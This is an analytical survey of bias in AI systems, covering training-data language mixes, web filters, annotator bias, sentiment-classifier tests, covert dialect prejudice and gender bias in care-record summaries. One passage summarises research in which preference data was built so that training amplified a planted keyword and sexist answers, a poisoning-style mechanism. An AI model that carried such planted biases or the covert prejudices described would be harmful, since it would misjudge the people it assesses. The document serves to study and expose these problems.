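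W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives a different figure for English, 49.5% of websites on 15 August 2026. The two figures need not conflict, since one counts pages and the other counts sites, whatever their size. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives English 55.6% in January 2015, 63.6% in January 2022 and 49.4% in January 2026. The method of counting probably changed during this period, so the recent fall is weak evidence that the web has become much less English. In the same series, German fell from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and then returned to 5.9%, which is unlikely to reflect what Germans were publishing.

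Developers can choose a different mix of languages from the one they find. English made up about 93% of the training data of GPT-3 (2020) and 90% of that of Llama 2 (2023), well above its share of the web. *MrBERT* (2026), a multilingual model for analysing text, was trained on 6.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 4.1 trillion, or 67%, were English and 0.01% were Irish. Apart from computer code and mathematics, the data contains only European languages, and it has more Hungarian than Italian, so its proportions match neither the web nor the number of speakers. Biderman and colleagues note that some powerful recent models, such as DeepSeek's, learn from large amounts of both English and Chinese.

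Few developers disclose the mix of their training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) describes a way to estimate the language mix from outside, by having a model generate 100,000 random sequences, identifying the language of each and assuming that the training data has the same proportions. The paper checks this assumption against Llama 2, one of the few models with published figures. The estimate could be misleading for a model whose later training pushed it towards answering in English.

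English text also favours one country's English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, some differing in spelling and others in the word used. For each pair they computed the American share of all occurrences in a dataset:

*P*(American) = *f*(American) / (*f*(American) + *f*(British))

In six sets of pretraining text, American spellings made up between 73% (Wikipedia) and 87% (a collection of books) of the occurrences of words whose spelling varies. Where the vocabulary differs, American words made up 61% to 75%.

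Because such pairs miss grammar and phrasing, the two researchers also built a score from every run of two to five words in a text. They looked up how often each run appears in American and in British books, took the logarithm of the ratio and gave more weight to runs that clearly distinguish the two varieties. The score correctly identified the country of 93% of 1,500 American and British news passages. Between 72% and 80% of the text in the six sets leaned American by this measure too.

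Whether that is too much depends on which populations are counted. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so an American share of 75% is not high for those two countries alone. But schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria, Australia and many other places also follow British conventions, and 75% is high when their readers are included.

Tests can have the same cultural bias as training data. The Global MMLU paper, cited by Biderman and colleagues, introduced a multilingual version of a popular knowledge test and found that 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. A developer who tunes a model to a translated test may teach it Western concepts in many languages.

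### What the filters remove

Developers filter raw web text because it is full of advertisements, computer code and pornography. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined this filtering in C4, a set of English web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train its T5 model. One filter deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. It removed 30 million of 395 million pages, about 8%, but 21% of the text, because the deleted pages were longer than average.

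The word-list filter disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about gay and transgender people. Because it ignores context, it can delete a support forum along with a pornographic site if both use the same words. Even if nobody intended this result, the apparently neutral rule creates representation bias that was not in the raw pages.

Dodge and colleagues also looked up where a sample of C4's pages was hosted and found that 51.3% were in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, 34 were hosted in India, one in the Philippines and fewer than one each in Pakistan and Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The real imbalance is probably smaller, because many websites from these countries are hosted elsewhere.

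A second kind of filter selects text for quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages, then used it to select pages resembling the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The filter was more likely to classify newspapers as high quality if they came from larger schools, or from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

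An article's subject and style had large effects on the filter's score. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. An article about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. A student newspaper that imitates the national press will therefore score well, and schools with more money may find it easier to produce one. The scores did not correlate with other notions of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary prizes.

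The sample covers only schools that used a particular website template, and it links articles to neighbourhoods rather than to individual writers. Still, it shows how a filter can reproduce patterns in the texts used as its model. Those texts come from a narrow group. In an open copy of the web articles that OpenAI used for GPT-2, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and British and American news outlets were the most common. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia were US presidents.

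Gururangan and colleagues argue that no selection of text is neutral, so developers should choose text that suits their purpose and explain the choice. That seems right, because a model trained on unfiltered text would learn from a lot of junk, and any filter favours some kinds of text over others.

### What annotators add

Auditing labels for bias means examining people's judgements instead of counting who is in the data. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined several widely used sets of tweets that people had rated for offensiveness. Tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled toxic. Models trained on these sets learned the association, and were up to twice as likely to classify such tweets as offensive as they were other tweets.

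The correlation alone could have an innocent explanation, such as the collected tweets in one dialect really being ruder. The team therefore ran an experiment on annotators and found that those told a tweet was in African American English were significantly less likely to label it offensive. The tweets had not changed, so at least some of the original labels must have come from annotators misreading the dialect.

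Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and compared their predictions for African American and Standard American English. The classifiers from all five sets showed racial bias, so the problem did not come from one careless team of annotators. As with the managers' ratings in the hiring example, adding more data of the same kind would not have solved it.

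### Why the counts do not predict the outputs

If an audit finds that training data is skewed in the same direction as a model's output, that does not prove the data caused the skew. Dodge and colleagues, for example, gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, 294,000 questions about pairs of people from different ethnic groups, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. They counted how often it linked each of 15 ethnicities with something good. "Jewish" was among the most favoured and "Arab" among the least. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

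This fits the idea that the model learned the association from C4. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles, so a different mix of news sources might produce a different model. But the study compares two groups in one model, and UnifiedQA was trained further on question-and-answer data, which could also have contributed.

Even a complete audit of the training data would leave out much of what shapes a model's output. The auditor has to guess which part of the data matters for a given request. For Stable Diffusion, captions that did not mention gender were a much better guide to the output than all captions together. A model's size and settings also affect how strongly it picks up a skew. Biderman and colleagues say that text used late in training influences a model more than text used early, so two models trained on identical data in a different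 order could behave differently.

A company may also alter requests before they reach the model. When DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI quietly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied although the model and its training data stayed the same, so an auditor relying on the training data alone would have predicted the wrong pictures.

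### Changing the data and training again

Retraining avoids most of these difficulties, because when two models are trained in the same way on different data, any difference between them beyond random variation comes from the data. Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with 20 extra answers by English learners.

Including equal numbers of people from each group is the natural remedy for a skewed face recognition dataset, but it can leave more bias than a mix that favours one group. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues found that training on more African faces than others produced more equal accuracy than training on a balanced mix. Even training on African faces alone produced less bias than the balanced mix. They also found that adding more pictures of people already in the dataset,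 instead of new people, could raise accuracy for every group.

Training on equal numbers of people from each group need not give equal error rates. Suppose a recogniser's error rate, in per cent, is 10/*n* for group A and 20/*n* for group B, perhaps because group B's photographs are darker, where *n* is the number of people from that group in the training set, in thousands. With 10,000 people from each group, the error rates are 1% and 2%. If the same total is split into about 6,700 from A and 13,300 from B, both are 1.5%. Equal error rates therefore require twice as many people from B as from A, and the recogniser becomes less accurate for A.

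This cannot be the full explanation, because the formula predicts a useless recogniser for any group with no pictures. Much of what a model learns from African faces must carry over to other faces. Researchers would also need to know each group's accuracy before recommending such a mix, since a gap can shrink when the best-served groups lose accuracy. Developers should test several mixes instead of assuming that the balanced one is fair.

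*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest experiment of this kind for language, which traces political slant through two stages of training. The researchers continued training two existing language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news or social media text from the left, centre or right of American politics. They then measured the models' leanings with statements from a political questionnaire. The leanings generally moved towards those of the added text, though often not far.

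Next, the team trained the resulting models to detect hate speech and misinformation. All were trained on the same labelled examples, so any differences had to come from the earlier text. Models previously trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against minorities such as Black people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against men and white people. In detecting misinformation, models tended to be stricter about sources with the opposite political leaning. Differences in overall accuracy were much smaller, so a developer who checked only the average could have missed the pattern.

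The experiment shows that slanted text can cause unequal errors in a task even when the task's labels are the same for every model. It does not measure how large the effect is in current products. RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by today's standards, and the team added deliberately partisan text at the end of training, where it probably had more influence than it would have had mixed into the original data. Training a leading model twice to test one change in its training data would be extremely expensive, so nearly all retraining evidence comes from small models.

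### Whether post-training removes or adds bias

Feng and colleagues' models had not gone through the post-training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Biderman and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ghate and colleagues suggesting that bias from pretraining persists through later fine-tuning, and conclude that correcting a model afterwards may have fundamental limits. They also point out that safety training often fails for questions in languages with little training data, so a correction made mainly in English may protect people who use other languages less.

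American English offers a mild but easily measured example. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models asked to write English, with no variety named, produced mostly American forms. Asking for British English raised the share of British forms but did not always make them the majority. This preference seems to have persisted from pretraining, but post-training may also have reinforced it. They also audited 21 public post-training datasets and found that every one favoured American forms, which had a share of 76% overall and 87% in the category comparing safer and less safe answers. The preference's persistence alone therefore can't show which stage is responsible.

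Preference data can strengthen a bias that none of the annotators share. An annotator who compares two answers records which one is better but not why. If the better-written answers also happen to describe engineers as men, a model trained on the annotators' choices may learn to write well and to describe engineers as men, because nothing in the data separates the two.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested this mechanism with an arbitrary keyword in place of a social prejudice. They took two small language models in which the keyword had no link with quality, and trained them on preferences in which the better answers tended to contain it. The share of answers with the keyword roughly doubled in one model and rose by about a third in the other. In a separate test, they built a model so that its sexist answers were better in other respects. Automatically selecting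 its highest-rated answers made sexist claims more frequent.

So biased preference data can increase a bias in a model that had shown no tendency to reward it. However, the researchers created the link between quality and bias themselves, and they say it is still unknown whether such links arise in ordinary training.

Biderman and colleagues point out that no study yet quantitatively connects the imbalance in training data with the bias in outputs across all stages of training. Nayeem and Rafiei come fairly close for American English. They examined the data, the models' internal handling of words and the finished text, and found a skew in the same direction at each stage. This does not show how much less American the output would be if, say, half the American text were removed.

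Biderman and colleagues think the real test of understanding is predicting which changes to the data would produce the output a developer wants. They see most fairness research as diagnosis after the fact, followed by trial and error. Existing suites of models built for studying training would let researchers follow a bias as it develops, but work on gender bias has made little use of them.

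## Matched-text experiments on sentiment analysis and dialect

In matched-input tests of sentiment classifiers, researchers change only a name, a nationality or the dialect of a text. A consistent difference in score shows that the changed words affect the system, but not how that effect arose.

### How a neutral word acquires a tone

Language models learn what a word means from the words that tend to appear near it, an idea Language Log traces to the linguist John Firth. In 2017 many programs stored each word as a *word vector*, a list of around 300 numbers, and words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. "Mexican" and "Italian" have fairly similar vectors because people use both words when writing about food, languages and countries. But if web pages often mention Mexicans in angry articles about immigration, the vector for "Mexican" also becomes more similar to the vectors for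 other words in those articles.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan measured this effect in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases* (2017). They adapted a psychological test in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. People are usually faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects with unpleasant ones, than the other way round. The researchers replaced reaction times with the similarity between word vectors. For any word *w*, they computed:

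*s(w) = average similarity of w to pleasant words − average similarity of w to unpleasant words*

They then compared two lists of words, *X* and *Y*:

*d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across both lists*

The value of *d* cannot exceed 2. It was 1.50 for flowers against insects and 1.41 for European American against African American first names, so the vectors separated the two sets of names almost as sharply as flowers from insects.

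Bryson (2017) warns against reading the psychological test as proof that people find flowers more pleasant than insects, because the test measures the two pairings only in combination. Likewise, a high *d* could mean that one set of names is close to unpleasant words, or only that the other set is closer to pleasant ones.

Word vectors also capture accurate information this way. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with women correlated at about 0.90 with women's share of that job in the United States. A program that learns only from which words occur together cannot distinguish such facts from prejudice.

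Speer, who ran a database of word meanings called ConceptNet, showed how these associations get into a sentiment classifier. ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* builds one from standard parts. Speer took ready-made vectors based on web pages and a published list of positive and negative words, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It was right about 95% of the words that Speer had held back for testing. To score a sentence, the program averaged the scores of its words, with higher numbers being more positive:

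| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| This example is okay | 2.80 |
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |
| Meh, this example sucks | −1.18 |

The program averages the scores of the words in a sentence, which makes the gap between two sentences smaller than the gap between the words that differ. It splits the sentence about food into six pieces, only one of which changes, so its scores for "Italian" and "Mexican" must differ by about ten points, roughly the same as the difference between "handily" and "unpopular". Speer had noticed the same problem when analysing restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants scored lower for no good reason. According to an account on the website gotcha!, the system had learned to associate "Mexican"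 with words like "illegal". A site that ranked restaurants by this score would have sent Mexican restaurants fewer customers, even if diners had praised the food equally.

Speer's labels were ordinary positive and negative words, so the differences between names and cuisines must have come from the vectors. Adding 800 examples of neutral words barely helped. Speer then tested 153 names from four ethnic backgrounds and found that background explained about 21% of the variation in their scores. That is a large effect, but most of the variation was between names of the same background, so a single pair such as Emily and Shaniqua is weak evidence.

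ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) reports similar behaviour in a released product, Google's Perspective tool for detecting abusive comments. Perspective rated "Hello, my name is Emily" 4% likely to be seen as toxic, and the same greeting with the name Shaniqua 21%. A suggestion to get Italian food scored 9%, while a suggestion to get Mexican food scored 29%.

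### Template sentences and the classifiers of 2018 to 2020

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 systems that fifty teams had submitted to a competition the two researchers helped run. The systems rated the intensity of an emotion in a tweet from 0 to 1. Alongside the real tweets, the teams had to score a second test set without being told where it came from. The researchers had made its 8,640 sentences from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was heartbreaking". They filled the gap with matching phrases like "my mom" and "my dad", or with first names common among African Americans or European Americans.

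These sentences have no correct score. The test assumes only that two sentences should get the same score if they differ just in the person mentioned. Most systems failed the test, though the differences were usually small. Of the 46 systems that rated anger, 21 consistently gave higher scores to sentences about women, 13 to sentences about men, and 12 showed no consistent difference. For the 21 systems, the average gap was 0.019 in pairs where the sentence about a woman scored higher. Most systems whose scores differed by race gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with African American names.

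A system can pass the statistical test because its errors are erratic. In the 12 systems that passed on anger, the two scores in a pair differed by about 0.04 on average, twice as much as in the systems that failed, but the differences went in both directions and cancelled out. An erratic error may matter more than a small consistent one to someone whose message the system misreads, though the consistent error matters more to a company comparing thousands of messages.

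Two further studies extended the method to age and disability. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, examined 15 sentiment tools and found that sentences with adjectives for youth were 66% more likely to get a positive score than the same sentences with adjectives for old age. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, found that inserting phrases about disability into sentences, including some phrases that disability organisations recommend, lowered sentiment scores and raised toxicity scores. In a large set of online comments used to train toxicity detectors, comments about mental illness often also discussed gun violence, homelessness or drug addiction, which would explain how even a respectful phrase could get a negative score.

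### Countries, politicians and Arab names

A language model reads a sentence as a whole instead of averaging fixed scores for its words, so it could in principle learn that nationality is irrelevant to tone. Choczyńska tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and Polish headlines about the economy. The model consistently gave otherwise identical sentences different scores depending on the country they mentioned. Mentions of gender or political parties also changed some scores, but much less.

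Choczyńska's remedy is to have the model hide every country and nationality before it scores the headline. This removes the difference by design, but it could also remove information, since whether a sanction or a trade deal is good news may depend on which countries are involved.

*BIPOLAR* (Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík, 2025) tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on mirrored statements about Russia and Ukraine, such as one country attacking or calling for peace. The models rated the sentiment of each statement from 0 to 100. On average, all five rated the statements about Ukraine more positively, whether the event was good or bad. The total difference for Llama 3 was about a fifth of that for Mistral, a model of similar size. But Russia invaded Ukraine, and a reader who knows this may reasonably find the mirrored statements different in tone. The test shows that the models' ratings depend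 on more than the wording, which matters to anyone using them to measure the tone of war reporting, but it doesn't establish that the difference is a prejudice.

Filip and colleagues also told the models to answer as a Russian or a Ukrainian citizen. This shifted the scores much more than translating the statements did. When answering as Ukrainians, all five models gave far lower scores to positive statements about Russia.

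With only two countries, it is hard to separate a general pattern from the peculiarities of one case. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences, in six languages, and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the person named. They measured inconsistency with *entropy*. If a share *pᵢ* of the names gets label *i*, the entropy of the sentence is:

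*H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*

The inconsistency measure is zero if every name gets the same label and highest if the names split evenly between positive, neutral and negative. Every model was inconsistent in every language tested. The models tended to favour politicians on the left and disfavour those on the far right, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for Western bias in Arabic. The researchers collected about 20,000 Arab and Western names, foods, drinks and other items, and put them into sentences based on real posts by Arabic speakers. The models were more likely to misclassify a positive sentence as negative if it contained an Arab item. They also often filled in Western items where the context called for Arab ones, such as an alcoholic drink after evening prayers. Models built specifically for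 Arabic did this too. Training on more Arabic text therefore does not fully solve the problem, partly because much Arabic text, including on Wikipedia, is about Western subjects.

### Neutral text and exaggerated tone

A group word has most influence when nothing else in the sentence settles the tone. Language models often see a tone in such sentences. Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, gave five models 7,323 tweets and 12,748 Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled neutral. The table shows how many the models called positive or negative:

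| Model | Neutral tweets misjudged | Neutral Reddit comments misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Older models trained on the same collection | 27.3% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.5% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.4% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.2% | 86.2% |

ChatGPT labelled a remark expressing surprise that tomorrow is Monday as negative, with the explanation that the writer was dreading work. Error rates varied with how many words a post contained about subjects such as work, money, family or religion. All five models mostly erred towards the negative on Reddit comments, but three of them mostly erred towards the positive on tweets, perhaps because the tweets contained more words about leisure and the future.

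The comparison with the older models exaggerates the problem. Those models were trained on labels from the same annotators, which showed them what counted as "neutral", while the language models were not. When Chen and colleagues tested the older tweet-trained model on Reddit comments, its error rate rose to 57.2%. The link between errors and particular subjects is also less certain than the reported correlations suggest. The team grouped posts by their share of, for example, work-related words and used each group's error rate. Grouping removes most of the variation between individual posts, which makes a correlation look stronger. All five models are now old and several were very small, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

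The more recent *Limitations in cultural context* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared native Chinese speakers' ratings of 200 words and 225 sentences with those of Chinese and international models. The models agreed closely with people on whether something was positive or negative, but generally rated the feeling as more intense, especially in ironic sentences and words for sensory experience. The dominance of English isn't an obvious explanation, because the test included Chinese models. The researchers suggest that exaggerated language in the training data and the models' lack of a body contribute, but comparing ratings cannot test either idea.

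### The people mentioned and the people writing

All these experiments change who or what a text mentions, so they do not show how accurately a classifier scores text written by different people. A tool could give "my son feels devastated" and "my daughter feels devastated" the same score and still often miss sadness in posts by men, if men express it differently. Measuring such errors requires text from real writers and a record of what they felt.

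In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social media platform whose users tag each post with their mood. The posts came from about 147,000 people who had given their gender as male or female. Before looking at the results, they registered two opposite predictions. Classifiers might do worse on women's posts, because women are often scarce in training data, or on men's, because men tend to find it harder to put feelings into words.

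The researchers counted reversals, where a classifier called a negative mood positive or a positive mood negative, separately from cases where it called an emotional post neutral. Reversals were significantly more common for men in all 18 combinations of a classifier with positive or negative mood, and in 115 of 144 combinations of a classifier with a specific mood tag. They were never significantly more common for women. Language models, which were not in the registered plan, showed the same pattern. Privacy rules kept the researchers from sending posts to outside companies, so they did not test the leading commercial models.

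The classifiers may have learned the problem from people. In a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, human annotators who did not know the writer's gender misidentified the emotion in 27.8% of their judgements of men's texts and 23.6% of their judgements of women's texts. The annotators may have missed signals in men's texts, which would be label bias, or men's texts may contain fewer clues, in which case better labels would help less. Neither dataset is enough to distinguish between these explanations.

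Smirnov and colleagues also worked out how the gap could mislead researchers. If equal shares of women and men express a feeling, and a classifier misses a share *e* of the women's posts and *e + Δ* of the men's, the feeling will appear more common among women by:

*k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1*

If a tool misses 40% of lonely posts by women and 46% of those by men, women will appear 11% lonelier than equally lonely men (0.60/0.54 − 1). The distortion exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood tag. These figures compare an all-female group with an all-male one, so the effect on a mixed sample is usually smaller. In the example, a rise in women's share of users from 50% to 60% would make loneliness appear to rise by only about 1%.

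The two problems call for different remedies. A developer can hide a name or nationality before scoring the text, as Choczyńska did, but hiding the writer's gender would not have changed the TalkLife results, because the classifiers never received it.

### Dialect and covert prejudice

Researchers can combine the two approaches by writing the same message in two dialects. The meaning stays constant, and only the apparent writer changes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, published in *Nature*. They gave five language models tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, then asked what a person who says such things is like. For each adjective *x*, they averaged this quantity over the pairs:

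*log [P(x after the African American English text) / P(x after the standard text)]*

A positive value means that the model found the adjective more likely for the speaker of African American English. The adjectives with the highest values included "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". Yet when the researchers asked openly about Black people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly chose favourable adjectives. Since 1933, psychologists have recorded which adjectives Americans associate with Black people, and the models' covert associations were more negative than any in those records.

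The prejudice also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When they had to choose between life imprisonment and death for a murderer, they chose death for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standard American English speakers. No court would decide a case on so little, so the figures show prejudice but don't measure how much it would affect a decision based on real evidence.

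The team also tested Appalachian and Indian English and found weaker effects, so a general bias against nonstandard English is at most part of the explanation. Training on human preferences had reduced the prejudice in the models' answers to direct questions but had not removed it from their judgements based on dialect, so a developer who tested only with direct questions would have concluded that the training had worked.

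Later work on German complicates this contrast. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found prejudice in every model they tested, and it was stronger when the prompt described someone as a dialect speaker than when it contained dialect text. One possible reason is that developers train models not to express open prejudice about race but have paid less attention to regional dialects.

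Dialect seems to matter less when the text contains real evidence for the answer. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether tweets supported or opposed Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden or Donald Trump. For tweets with the same true stance, they compared how often the models recognised that stance in each dialect. The abstract highlights a link between African American English and opposition to Trump, but in the detailed results the link is clear in only one model, and it is weak there. The models' average gaps between dialects ranged from 0.04 to 0.09.

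The observed gap is close to what chance would produce. The team had only 339 tweets that software had identified as African American English. If these were spread evenly over three politicians and two stances, each comparison would use about 57 tweets. With so few, a model that is right 80% of the time would show an average gap of around 0.05 through random variation alone. The results show no sign of a large bias, though a larger sample might reveal a small one. They also do not contradict the findings of Hofmann and colleagues, whose models had to judge a stranger's character without any relevant information.

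Models can also show hidden associations when the prompt contains names instead of dialect. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the test of flowers and insects for chatbots whose internal workings are secret. They gave a model two names typical of different groups and a list of words, and asked it to put one of the names beside each word. They also asked it to make relative decisions, such as how to assign two people to two roles. Models that showed little bias on existing tests still produced stereotyped pairings about race, gender, religion and health.

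Forcing a model to choose probably enlarges the effect. A model that has to put either "Ben" or "Julia" beside "science" can use only the association, whereas a request for help with a science lesson doesn't require such a choice. Relative decisions are closer to real use, since employers do choose between candidates, and tests that change only the name on a job application examine that case directly.

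### Whether template sentences measure bias

Template sentences are short, artificial and often odd, which can distort the result. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) filled three sets of templates with words for six racial groups. They trained ten language models to classify sentiment and measured how often each one labelled a positive or neutral sentence negative. On one of the template sets, most models made this error significantly more often for sentences about White people than the average across groups. The error rate was also higher for sentences about African Americans, though often by a smaller amount. Four of these models and two others gave broadly similar results when asked for the sentiment without the extra training, so the training is unlikely to be the cause.

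Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against White people. They suggest that the results reflect *markedness*, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers mention a "Black president" but seldom a "White president", much as caption writers stated the gender of female mechanics more often than that of male mechanics. A template such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" is unlike most of the text the model was trained on, so the model may respond to it unpredictably.

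This is plausible but untested. Testing it directly would require training a language model from scratch on text that states everyone's race equally often, which would be very expensive. Another possibility is that writers who mention whiteness are often discussing racism, so the model has learned to associate "White" with negative text, just as Speer's classifier did with "Mexican". The association would then be real, but it would be weak evidence of how the model treats White people in ordinary text, where nobody states their race. Comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO" would at least show how much the added word changes the score.

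The criticism applies most strongly to templates that name a race. Tests that use first names avoid the unusual wording, but names differ in more than ethnicity. "Shaniqua" is rarer than "Emily" and may suggest a different social class. Using many names per group reduces the influence of any one name, but it doesn't help if most names in a group share another trait, such as rarity.

Tests on natural text avoid artificial sentences, but the texts they compare usually don't match exactly. The men and women on TalkLife wrote different posts about different events, and Dubreuil and colleagues had to use software to identify the dialect. A good compromise is to take sentences that people wrote and change only the name or item, as Naous and colleagues did in Arabic. They still found a difference, so artificial wording cannot explain all the bias found with matched texts. However, the sentences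 have to suit both versions, because a Western name in a post about breaking the Ramadan fast could be as unusual as the phrase "White cartoonist".

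## Matched-record and balanced-input experiments on summarisation

A summariser can disadvantage a group without writing anything false, through what it omits or how it words what it keeps. Researchers look for both by comparing summaries of matched inputs, which differ only in the group described. They also give summarisers a known mix of viewpoints and check which ones remain in the summary.

### How a minority view disappears

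Suppose 60 men and 40 women each make one point about an allergy drug. 45 men and 15 women say it relieved their sneezing, 15 men and 10 women say it made them drowsy, and the other 15 women say it gave them heart palpitations. A summariser that has room for two points and picks the most frequent will report relief (60 comments) and drowsiness (25). It will omit the palpitations, although more than a third of the women reported them and a doctor would want to know about them first.

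In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) tested programs that summarise a collection of tweets by selecting some of them. They used three collections, including 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, in which women mentioned serious side effects, such as palpitations, that men did not. Most of the programs represented women and men, or supporters of different US parties, in proportions that differed from those in the source tweets, even though the groups' tweets were of similar quality.

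Language models write new sentences, which makes omissions harder to spot. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 two favourable and two unfavourable reviews of a chair. The summary mentioned the low price, how the chair helped carers, a strong smell and some doubts about quality. It left out that the red chair was closer to neon orange, that the footrest was unstable and that one buyer had lost money returning it. Because the summary included both praise and criticism, a reader would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

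### Care records with the gender swapped

English councils allocate social care according to need, which they judge partly from social workers' notes. More than half of the councils use language models to support social workers, according to the London School of Economics statement *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025). Some of these tools summarise recorded conversations, so transcription errors can also reach the summary. *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether such models describe the same needs differently in women and men.

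Social workers at a London council wrote a short description of each older person's needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words and removed those in which gender affected the case, such as any that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, then generated a version of each with the gender swapped. Rickman discarded every pair in which the two versions differed in the number or length of their sentences, ignoring words like "man" and "woman". This left matched records for 617 people, with an average age of 82.5.

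Four models summarised both versions of each record: Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024, and two older models from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. Each did so at six settings for maximum length. That makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 matched pairs. (The LSE statement gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.)

To compare tone, Rickman scored the summaries with two sentiment classifiers. A third classifier gave the original records different scores when only the gender changed, so Rickman rejected it. The scores went into a regression of this form:

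*sentiment = model + gender + (model × gender) + length limit + record + error*

The *model × gender* term shows whether the gap between women and men varies between summarisers. The *record* term gives each person a separate baseline for each model, so that a grim case history does not count as bias. For individual words, Rickman required a difference to pass two tests. The first compared the word's total counts in summaries about women and men, with a correction for testing thousands of words. The second was a regression that allowed for the record and the length limit.

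Llama 3 showed no significant difference between women and men in sentiment, in themes or in any single word. Gemma showed many:

| Word | Uses in Gemma's summaries about women | Uses in its summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

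Both classifiers rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive. In a care record, this can put women at a disadvantage because a more positive summary may understate their needs. Gemma's summaries of men used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health. It described one 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history" and poor mobility, but described the woman with the matching record as independent "despite her limitations". It listed a man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, but called them "health complications" when the patient was a woman.

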